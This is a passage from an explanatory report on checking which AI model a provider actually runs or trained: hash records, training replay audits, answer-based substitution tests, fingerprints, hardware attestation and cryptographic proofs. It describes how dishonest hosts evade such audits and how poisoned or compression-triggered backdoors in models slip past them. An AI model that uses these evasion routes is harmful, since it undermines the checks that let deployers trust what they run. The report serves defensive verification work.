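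Existing formats leave gaps. A draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would record hashes of the original, the compressed file and the compression program. A hash identifies the program but doesn't explain how to build an equivalent one on another kind of machine. The draft also sets an error tolerance for each layer of the model, but a targeted edit could stay within it. Liu and Tsai found that none of the formats they examined required the imatrix to be recorded as an input to the compression.

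A compressed copy can be dangerous even if it was made faithfully from its original. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare a model whose malicious behaviour stays hidden until someone compresses it. Repeating the compression would reproduce the malicious copy exactly and so would not expose the attack. The hospital should therefore run its safety tests on the compressed model as well as the original.

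### Fine-tuned models and adapters

A similar record can describe fine-tuning, naming the parent model, the training data, the settings and the child model, each with a hash where possible. A checker usually can't confirm the record by repeating the training. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that even someone who follows a training recipe faithfully won't get the same weights on different hardware. Without further evidence, the checker has to trust whoever signed the record. Statistical tests of descent may show that two models are related, but not that the training followed the agreed procedure.

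Adapters make part of the problem easier. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainer leaves the original weights W₀ untouched and learns two small matrices, B and A. The software then uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r, the rank, sets the size of the small matrices and α sets the strength of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It can be a separate file with its own signature, while the original keeps its old hash and the publisher's signature. The hospital would then have to question only the adapter.

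The adapter's signed record should include the hash of its base model. When Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) removed this kind of link from a small test system in *ReplayAudit*, a trainer could swap the base model undetected. The adapter and base model are no longer separate if somebody merges the adapter into the weights and saves the result as one file. Even a small adapter can introduce harmful behaviour, so its size is no reason to trust it.

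### Re-running parts of the training

Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to fine-tune the model on past orders. The contractor could skip some of the training, use a cheaper model or add its own data. The hospital could check by repeating the whole job, but then it wouldn't need the contractor.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a check that requires less computation, originally to settle who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training. A checker picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts small differences due to hardware. The proposal assumed that fake checkpoints would take as much computation to make as real ones. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) disproved this with attacks that produced convincing fakes using much less computation.

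In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close these gaps by computing the random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed fixed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one item would produce a completely different order. This makes it hard to construct a false training history that fits the finished weights.

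Choi and colleagues also found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. A checker can test each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the trainer claims to have just used, and false checkpoints tend not to show the effect. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these tests used 1% of the data and would have added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The tests could not detect extra data that the trainer never mentioned. Re-running an interval of training could detect it, but only if the checker picked the interval in which the data was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method misses small data additions and weight edits, either of which could insert a backdoor.

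The allowance for hardware differences is a weak point in all such schemes, because a cheat can hide changes within it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) had already concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. Much of the later work tries to remove the allowance by making training exactly repeatable:

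- The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, though only for small models.
- In *Verde* (2025), a referee compares the checkpoints of two trainers who disagree and narrows the dispute to the first step where they differ. With 10 checkpoints per round, the trainers repeat about 11% of the training.
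- Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. A checker may therefore not need the same chips, although training involves other operations too.
- The developers of OPEN-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, made its whole training run repeatable, even on ordinary computers. The price was matrix multiplication several times slower than usual, which contributed to their using far less training data than a comparable model had.

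Xia and colleagues applied exact repetition to fine-tuning with adapters. The contractor records a hash at each training step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the record. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the record is sealed. For each step, the auditor restores the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results bit for bit. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched.

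Even with exact matching, an auditor who checks only a sample of steps can miss the falsified ones. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking a falsified one is 5% when there is one, 23% when there are five and 41% when there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps where the contractor's own log looked unusual. Using training runs they had falsified themselves, they calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of picking a falsified step, then timed audits of that size on a single honest run. When five steps had too high a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), the method needed 12 checks instead of the 37 needed with purely random choice, and the median audit time fell by 49%. With ten such steps it fell by 67%. Skipped updates looked normal in the log, so when there were five of them the method needed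 46 checks instead of 37, and an audit of that size took 38% longer. A real auditor couldn't set the number of checks this way, because that requires knowing which steps were falsified.

Exact repeatability also slows the contractor's training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts, and the auditor needed the same type of GPU and the same software. The auditor must also see the model and the training data, which would be acceptable for the hospital's open-weight model but not for a company's secret one. For secret models, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, repeat sampled parts of the training inside a protected area of the provider's own hardware, again allowing for small numerical differences when they compare results. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses cryptographic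 proofs that the training was correct, which take a lot of computation to generate.

Poisoned data can pass these checks just as it can pass a signature check. If someone had slipped false orders into the pharmacy's records beforehand, every replayed step would still match.

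## Recognising a model from its answers or its weights

Signatures, rebuilt files and training records all depend on a file or a log that the checker can trust. A customer who pays an outside company to run a model may have neither. The customer sends questions to an endpoint, the web address where the company offers the model, and gets text back. If the company that rents the server to the hospital also runs the model, the pharmacy sees only the answers and has to judge from them whether the company is running the agreed model.

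### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem: could two collections of answers have come from the same source? Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the service gives every possible answer with the same probability as the genuine model. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets from Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
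2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from the service and as many from a trusted copy of the model, which makes 250 from each. The answers were up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token. This count is their similarity, k(y, y′).
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two collections:

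 MMD = (average k within the trusted answers) + (average k within the service's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two)

5. Shuffle all the answers into two new piles at random and compute the distance again, many times over. The share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If it is below a chosen level, such as 5%, flag the service.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "take with food" and "take with water", and the service answers "take after food" and "swallow after food". The two answers within each collection share two words, so the average within each collection is 2. The four comparisons between the collections give 2, 1, 1 and 0 shared words, an average of 1. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, whereas two identical sources would give about 0 on average. Four answers are too few to rule out chance, so the test needs hundreds.

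The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against compressed copies and copies with a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In a harder version, which compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected nearly every swap for an entirely different model. The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family, such as using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in place of the 70-billion one, where power was about 75%. This weakness matters because using a smaller model from the same family is an obvious way for a host to save money.

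In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints offering Llama models at nine companies, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, fewer than one false alarm would be expected across the 31 tests. Each audit cost under a dollar. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would, but this doesn't show that anyone swapped models, since compression, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings also changes the answers. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

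### How a dishonest host could pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines hosts that try to evade an audit, which the 2024 audit did not have to deal with. A host can send only some of the requests to a cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, the power of the two-sample test fell to about 5%, no better than the rate at which it flags honest services by accident. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy. These results are much worse than Gao and colleagues' median, although their figure also covered watermarks and stronger compression.

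Simpler checks did worse:

- Asking a model what it is fails if the host adds an instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Even without such an instruction, models answered questions about their own size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.
- Classifiers trained to tell the text of a compressed model from that of its original were right about half the time, as a coin toss would be.
- On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. A host could also recognise the questions of a well-known test and pass only those to the genuine model.

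Honest hosts of the same model also give different answers. Cai and colleagues switched off the random choice of tokens and sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copy of the same model. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Token probabilities are more informative than text, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. But many services don't reveal them, and the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that requires probabilities only from the auditor's own copy. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks them all by the probabilities the copy assigns. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The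 pharmacy could use this test because the hospital has the exact file the host is supposed to run.

### Audits of resellers

A reseller adds another company between the customer and the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in 187 research papers. They used LLMmap to test eight models at each of three popular resellers (24 endpoints). LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. For example, the endpoints that two resellers sold as GPT-5 gave answers most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

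These 11 cases may not all be fraud. In two of them, the closest match was a more expensive model than the advertised one (GPT-4o for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini), which a cheating reseller would have no reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues also measured error rates on six endpoints they had set up, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. The rates for the two-sample test were 4.67% and 18.67%.

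A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee good service either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A drop like that would matter more to a hospital than many substitutions would, so a hospital should test a hosted model on the tasks it will be used for, as well as check its identity.

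Newer methods mostly aim to make audits cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask for very short answers, such as a random letter, number or colour. Language models favour some numbers over others, and the favourites vary from model to model. An audit uses 250 requests across five such questions and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. It had high detection rates across 240 possible swaps among 16 models. However, it also flagged some models when only their settings had changed.

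The method can also estimate how much of the traffic a reseller diverts. Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers, a known substitute picks it in 20%, and it appears in 50% of the reseller's answers. If π is the diverted share, then 0.6(1 − π) + 0.2π = 0.5, so π is 25%. This assumes the reseller diverts test questions and ordinary ones at the same rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a similar estimate and calculates how many requests an audit will need.

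*KBF* (2026) compares endpoints on questions at the edge of what a model knows. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a trial and raised no false alarm on 16 genuine endpoints. Sixteen is a small sample, and a method that wrongly flags 17% of genuine endpoints would still have a 5% chance of clearing all of them. In a field study of six platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

The pharmacy's system is an agent, so its choice of tools may reveal more than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the two-sample test to those choices. If the trusted copy checks the stock before ordering in 90% of trials and the hosted one in 70%, and both order immediately in the remaining trials, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A repeated test would show whether chance could explain a gap that large.

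### From a flag to an accusation

Even a fairly accurate test mostly flags honest hosts if cheating is rare. Imagine 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 substitute a model, and a test with 80% power and 5% false alarms:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a model | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

Fewer than half of the flagged endpoints have substituted anything. If 400 of the 1,000 endpoints were cheating, the same test would flag 320 of them and 30 honest ones, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. A flag is therefore much more likely to be correct for an anonymous reseller than for an established host.

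Repeating the test helps if the errors are random. A second round with fresh answers would flag 32 of the 40 cheats again, but only two or three of the 48 honest endpoints. It doesn't help with an honest host whose software or settings differ from the reference, since that host will fail every time. Before accusing its host, the pharmacy should therefore ask the hospital's engineers to look for other explanations:

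1. Run the hospital's own file with the same instructions, software version and sampling settings as the host, and use its answers as the reference.
2. Set up the same file on a second machine that the hospital controls, preferably with different hardware. If the test flags this installation too, it is picking up something other than a change of model.
3. Repeat the test with new prompts that look like ordinary orders, spread over several days, so that the host can't easily recognise them.
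4. Ask the host about compression, settings and recent updates.
5. Compare the answers with those of likely substitutes, especially smaller models from the same family. A close match to one of them is more telling than a general difference.

If the flag still stands after these checks, the pharmacy can fairly tell the host that the answers don't match the agreed model. To prove a substitution, it would need evidence from inside the server, such as proof from the hardware of what the server ran. A passed test is also limited evidence, because the host could switch models the next day.

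### Testing whether one model descends from another

A checker sometimes needs to know instead whether one model was derived from another. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model and claim to have trained it from scratch, or a hospital might learn of a flaw in one model and need to find everything derived from it. Statistical tests can detect the relationship even where nobody can rebuild a copy exactly. The tests in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) use only the models' answers, while those in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) need the weights.

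| | Access needed | Null hypothesis | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the possible parents and unrelated "control" models | The suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a control | 5–10% of reported parents were wrong; the test missed 10–20% of derived models |
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights of both models | The two models started training from independent random weights | The test found all 69 related pairs among 210; the tester sets the false-alarm rate |

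Nikolić and colleagues give all the models the same short random prompts, up to 3,000 of them, and record the next token that each model produces. Similarity is the share of prompts on which two models produce the same token. Unrelated models agree now and then, so there is no fixed threshold, and the control models show how much agreement to expect. Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 500 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. The test statistic is

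z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5

Chance would produce a value this high less than once in 250,000 trials. The suspect must pass this comparison with every control. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the test uses stricter limits for smaller p-values. With ten controls, the smallest p-value can be at most 0.5%, and only the largest may reach 5%.

These limits cover only chance errors. Models trained on similar data can resemble each other without being related, and the test started to report such pairs as related when it used more prompts. The choice of controls matters even more. In a benchmark that included specialised models, fewer than 10% of the reported parents were right when the test used four controls picked at random. If all the controls were general models, a medical model could look like the child of any other medical model. The benchmarks covered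 over 600 models, but none had more than 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to hide their origins. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of reporting a set of possible parents, which should include all the true ones with a probability chosen in advance.

Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Two models trained from different random starting weights may develop similar units in different positions, whereas fine-tuning leaves each unit where it was. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With five units, all the positions would match by chance once in 120 times, and real layers have thousands of units. The test recognised a relative of Llama 2 even after training on another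 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

Someone hiding a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which defeats the test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that works despite shuffling and can also compare models with different architectures. It has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked as expected. Neither test detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model has its own random starting weights, so the two models count as independent under the null hypothesis.

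Even a perfect test of descent would only have confirmed that PoisonGPT came from GPT-J-6B, without revealing the edited fact.

### Planted fingerprints

An owner who expects others to copy a model can plant a fingerprint in it before release, usually a set of secret questions with unusual answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reconstructs one such method, Chain & Hash. The owner writes ten secret questions and uses a hash to assign each of them one of 256 prepared answers. The owner then fine-tunes the model on 1,920 examples of these questions in many variations, mixed with 220 ordinary examples. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it all ten questions, and two matching answers are enough to claim it.

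If an unrelated model picked from the 256 answers at random, the chance of two or more matches would be

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,500. A real model would rarely use the list at all. Because the hash fixes the answers, a false claimant can't simply write down whatever a model happens to reply. He could still try new questions until two of them matched, so an honest owner should deposit a hash of the questions with somebody independent before releasing the model. *iSeal* (2025) ties the fingerprint to a secret key instead, to stop outsiders from triggering it or claiming the model by guesswork.

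Fingerprints seem to survive compression well. Chain & Hash scored between 0.6 and 0.9 after compression to 8 bits and the same at 4 bits, when a score of 0.2, or two matches out of ten, would have been enough. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after compression, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. These results call for some caution because a method's developers usually run the tests themselves.

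Merging is harder to judge because the result depends on the mixture. Averaging a fingerprinted model with an unmarked relative, at a weight of 10% for the fingerprinted one, leaves only a tenth of the planted change. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) therefore tests every share from 10% to 90%, and a claim that a fingerprint "survives merging" means little unless it specifies the share. Fingerprints are less likely to survive deliberate removal than any of these everyday changes, so a missing fingerprint doesn't show that a model is unrelated.

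Some methods compare features that a model already has, without planting anything in it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive fine-tuning clearly lowered the similarity scores of some methods that compare weights, while the scores of its own proposed method stayed close to the maximum.

Fingerprints are of limited use to the pharmacy. Only the publisher could have planted one in the original model, and only someone who knows the secret questions can check it. Fingerprints are also durable, which helps an owner but makes them a poor check for tampering. A copy that the host has compressed further or retrained to favour one supplier would probably still give the secret answers.

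## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of what a machine ran

An outside test can make the pharmacy suspicious of its host, but evidence of what the server ran has to come from the server. The host controls that machine and could falsify its reports. The hospital can instead rely on a chip that signs the report with a key the host can't reach, or ask for evidence that the host could hardly produce without running the right model.

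### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about the software it has loaded. It usually comes with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of encrypted memory that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. For the pharmacy's agent, attestation would work like this:

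1. The host starts the agreed software inside a TEE. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, called the measurement.
2. The hospital sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with this number, using a private key inside the chip.
4. The hospital checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the chip's maker, such as Intel or AMD.
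5. It checks that the random number is the one it sent and that the measurement is the hash it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital releases what the software needs to start work, such as its order data or a decryption key.

Without the random number, the host could save a good statement, change the software and present the old statement. The software should also create its own key pair inside the TEE and include the public key in the signed statement, so the hospital can encrypt its data for that TEE alone. Otherwise the host could forward the hospital's request to a genuine machine and process the orders on a different one.

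Most large models run on GPUs, which need their own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The Intel processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, the NVIDIA GPU adds a report about itself, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed.

### Including the weights in the measurement

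The measurement covers the software the processor loaded at launch, typically an operating system and the program that runs the model. The weights are usually a separate file that this program reads later. If nothing hashes that file, the host can replace it with a cheaper model and the attestation will stay the same. Kliukovkin found a similar gap in KServe, where operators can check the program but not the weights it fetches.

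To close the gap, the hospital can build the expected hash of the weights into the program, which then refuses to load any other file. The host can't change the hash without changing the program, and so the measurement. Alternatively, the program can hash whatever file it loads and add the result to a special register in the security hardware. No software can set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

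new value = H(old value, hash of the weights)

where H is a hash function. The register reaches the expected value only if the machine has recorded the expected items in the expected order. If the host swapped the weights, the hospital might see this, with invented entries:

| Item | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at launch | a41f07 | a41f07 |
| Register after loading the weights | 6be290 | d1937c |

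Without the second row, the hospital would have accepted the server.

The hospital also has to know what the measured program can do. If the program accepts a remote command to load an adapter, the host could use that command after the check without changing the measurement taken at launch.

### A deployed service and its slowdown

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud rents out A3 machines, which combine NVIDIA's H100 GPU with Intel's TDX, a technology for protecting whole virtual machines. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Microsoft's Azure was the only other cloud service offering the H100 in confidential mode at the time. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

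Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on Blackwell B200 GPUs by running the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, adapted software | under 1% |
| Answering on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering on four GPUs, adapted software | about 1.5% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, adapted software | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13%; 24% in a test with 8-bit numbers |

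Much of the slowdown comes from software that wasn't written for an encrypted GPU. Every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one test, a standard program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating an answer, which added about 2.2 milliseconds. Each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Bundling the commands and copying results in the background removed nearly all of the delay on a single GPU.

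With several GPUs, some of the slowdown remains because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. On eight GPUs, the slowdown fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. The pharmacy's orders are short, but its compressed model fits on one GPU, so its slowdown would depend mostly on the host's software.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may well have an interest in low figures, although they published unfavourable ones too. They didn't measure how long attestation or start-up takes, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

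### Attesting a training run

A chip can also record how a model was made. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a prototype from Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have and that contains registers of the kind described above.

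When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and important system files. AICert then records the training procedure, the data and the finished weights. The TPM's signed certificate links these records, so nobody can attach the training record to a different model.

This avoids the main difficulty with re-running training, which is that the training has to be exactly repeatable. If a contractor fine-tuned the pharmacy's model this way, the hospital could check that the recorded data hash matches the order records it supplied and that the recorded weights hash matches the file it received.

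The 2024 prototype couldn't yet do this job for a hospital. It handled only fine-tuning on data publicly available online, and it ran only on Microsoft's Azure. No third party had audited it. It also relied on a virtual TPM, which a cloud company provides in software, so the auditor has to trust that company as well.

The certificate shows which data the contractor used for fine-tuning, but somebody still has to inspect the data. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they claim a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, and they later concede that the project doesn't address poisoned data.

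### Attackers with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processor's TEE. A host that can break attestation could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

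Neither processor maker promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, on the grounds that its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks.

Some companies that use TEEs add their own defences. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) includes a reply from Meta, which uses AMD's technology for WhatsApp. Meta said its extra protections would stop attackers who used these physical attacks from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attackers could extract secrets.

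Customers could easily misunderstand what confidential computing protects against. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, say it keeps out people with physical access, which Intel and AMD explicitly don't promise. This matters to the pharmacy because the host it wants to check owns the machine. Attestation should still stop a host from quietly swapping a file to save money, since a physical attack takes far more effort. It protects valuable secrets less well when the hospital has no reason to trust the machine's owner.

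### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing secret inputs, such as a private model's weights. It depends on cryptography instead of a chip. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). The commitment prevents the host from changing the weights later, as a hash would, but also lets the host prove facts about the weights without disclosing them.

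Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. Many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy, and the host claims that the values of f at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 15.

1. The host adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 5 + 5x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 10 = 15.
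2. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and computes g(3) = 20.
3. The host sends h(y) = 7 + 6y, which is f with x set to 3. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 7 + 13 = 20.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 2, and computes h(2) = 19. It then confirms that f(3, 2) is also 19.

If the host claimed a total of 16, it would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 5 + 6x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly differ at a random x. At x = 3 the false line gives 23 instead of 20. The host then needs another false line to support the 23, and the last check fails.

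The checker evaluates f only once, at the end. This saves little work with four values, but a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, f depends on the weights, and the checker uses the commitment to get the final value. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the host proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof about secret weights shows only that some set of weights produces the answer. The checker therefore needs a separate reason to believe that those weights are the advertised model. The hospital has an advantage because it has the model file and can compute the commitment itself.

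### What the proofs cost

The usual reference point is zkLLM, a system from 2024. When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, producing a proof took 388 seconds, but the proof was only 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to check.

Some widely repeated estimates of how long zkLLM takes are much too high. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, estimate that zkLLM would take about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to validate it. *DiFR* repeats the numbers, but correctly describes them as the times for making commitments and proofs, respectively. Both papers multiply the times for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model by the number of tokens. But Xia and colleagues report that proving one such pass takes 803 seconds and covers 2,048 tokens, so a single pass over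 the finished text can cover the whole answer in about 13 minutes. The commitment to the weights, which took 986 seconds, can be reused for later answers.

Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a better GPU. *Sable* also doesn't yet hide the weights. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 proven tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for ordinary use, but the claim comes from a blog post that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

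Proving times per token can also mislead, because short texts take longer per token to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2, using a proof system called DeepProve. Going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. Xia and colleagues cite a peak of 174 tokens per minute for DeepProve on a model of the same size.

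Most of these systems also prove a slightly different computation from what hosts normally run. They replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which can change the word the model picks when two candidates are nearly tied. An honest host may then be unable to prove the answer it gave. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead leaves the running model unchanged and proves that randomly chosen pieces of its work are correct within rounding error. Proving this for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time and produced an 8 MiB proof. Song reports that a proof of this size takes about 10 milliseconds to check.

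The random choice weakens the guarantee. With Song's default settings, a host could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves randomly chosen layers of a model, and reports one trial on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Proofs of training are even slower, since the host has to prove every step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At these rates, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take from about five hours to nearly three days.

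Proving something about the finished model takes less computation than proving how it was trained. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor chooses some inputs, and the publisher proves how well the committed model performs on them. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the proof took 53 seconds to generate and 0.4 seconds to check, regardless of how long the training had taken. Such a proof could support a claimed test score, which a signature can't. So far, though, the benchmark has used artificial inputs.

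### Repeating part of the work

A checker who has the model can run it again, without a trusted chip or a long proof. The main obstacle is rounding differences between runs. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model, with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. *EigenAI* (2026) removes these differences by controlling the hardware and software so tightly that repeated runs match bit for bit. Other methods allow for small differences.

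In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the host records a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. Just before choosing each token, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers. Rounding affects the largest numbers least, so the host records the 128 largest once every 32 tokens.

The host saves space by storing a polynomial that passes through these numbers. If the number at position 2 is 5 and the number at position 4 is 9, the line y = 1 + 2x passes through both, and the host stores only 1 and 2. The fingerprint for 32 tokens takes 258 bytes. To check it, the hospital runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and compares the largest numbers. Checking is much faster than writing the answer because the model can process all the words at once.

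Ong and colleagues count how many of the 128 numbers have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on various hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches. Runs with a changed system prompt had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. With a limit of 38 mismatches, the method made no errors. But Ong and colleagues chose their limits after looking at the errors in some of the same tests, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than it seems.

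TOPLOC is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers that its developers didn't control. The developers used TOPLOC to check the text these computers generated, paid for valid results and penalised invalid ones. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it.

A host can still cheat by letting a small model write the answer and running the genuine model over it once to produce the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this and also expect small changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. This seriously limits the method's use for the pharmacy, whose host might retrain the model slightly to favour one supplier.

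*DiFR* closes the first of these gaps by checking the choice of words. The software scores each possible next token, adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a starting number called the seed, so if the hospital knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise and should nearly always get the same token.

| Next token | Score | Noise | Total |
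|---|---|---|---|
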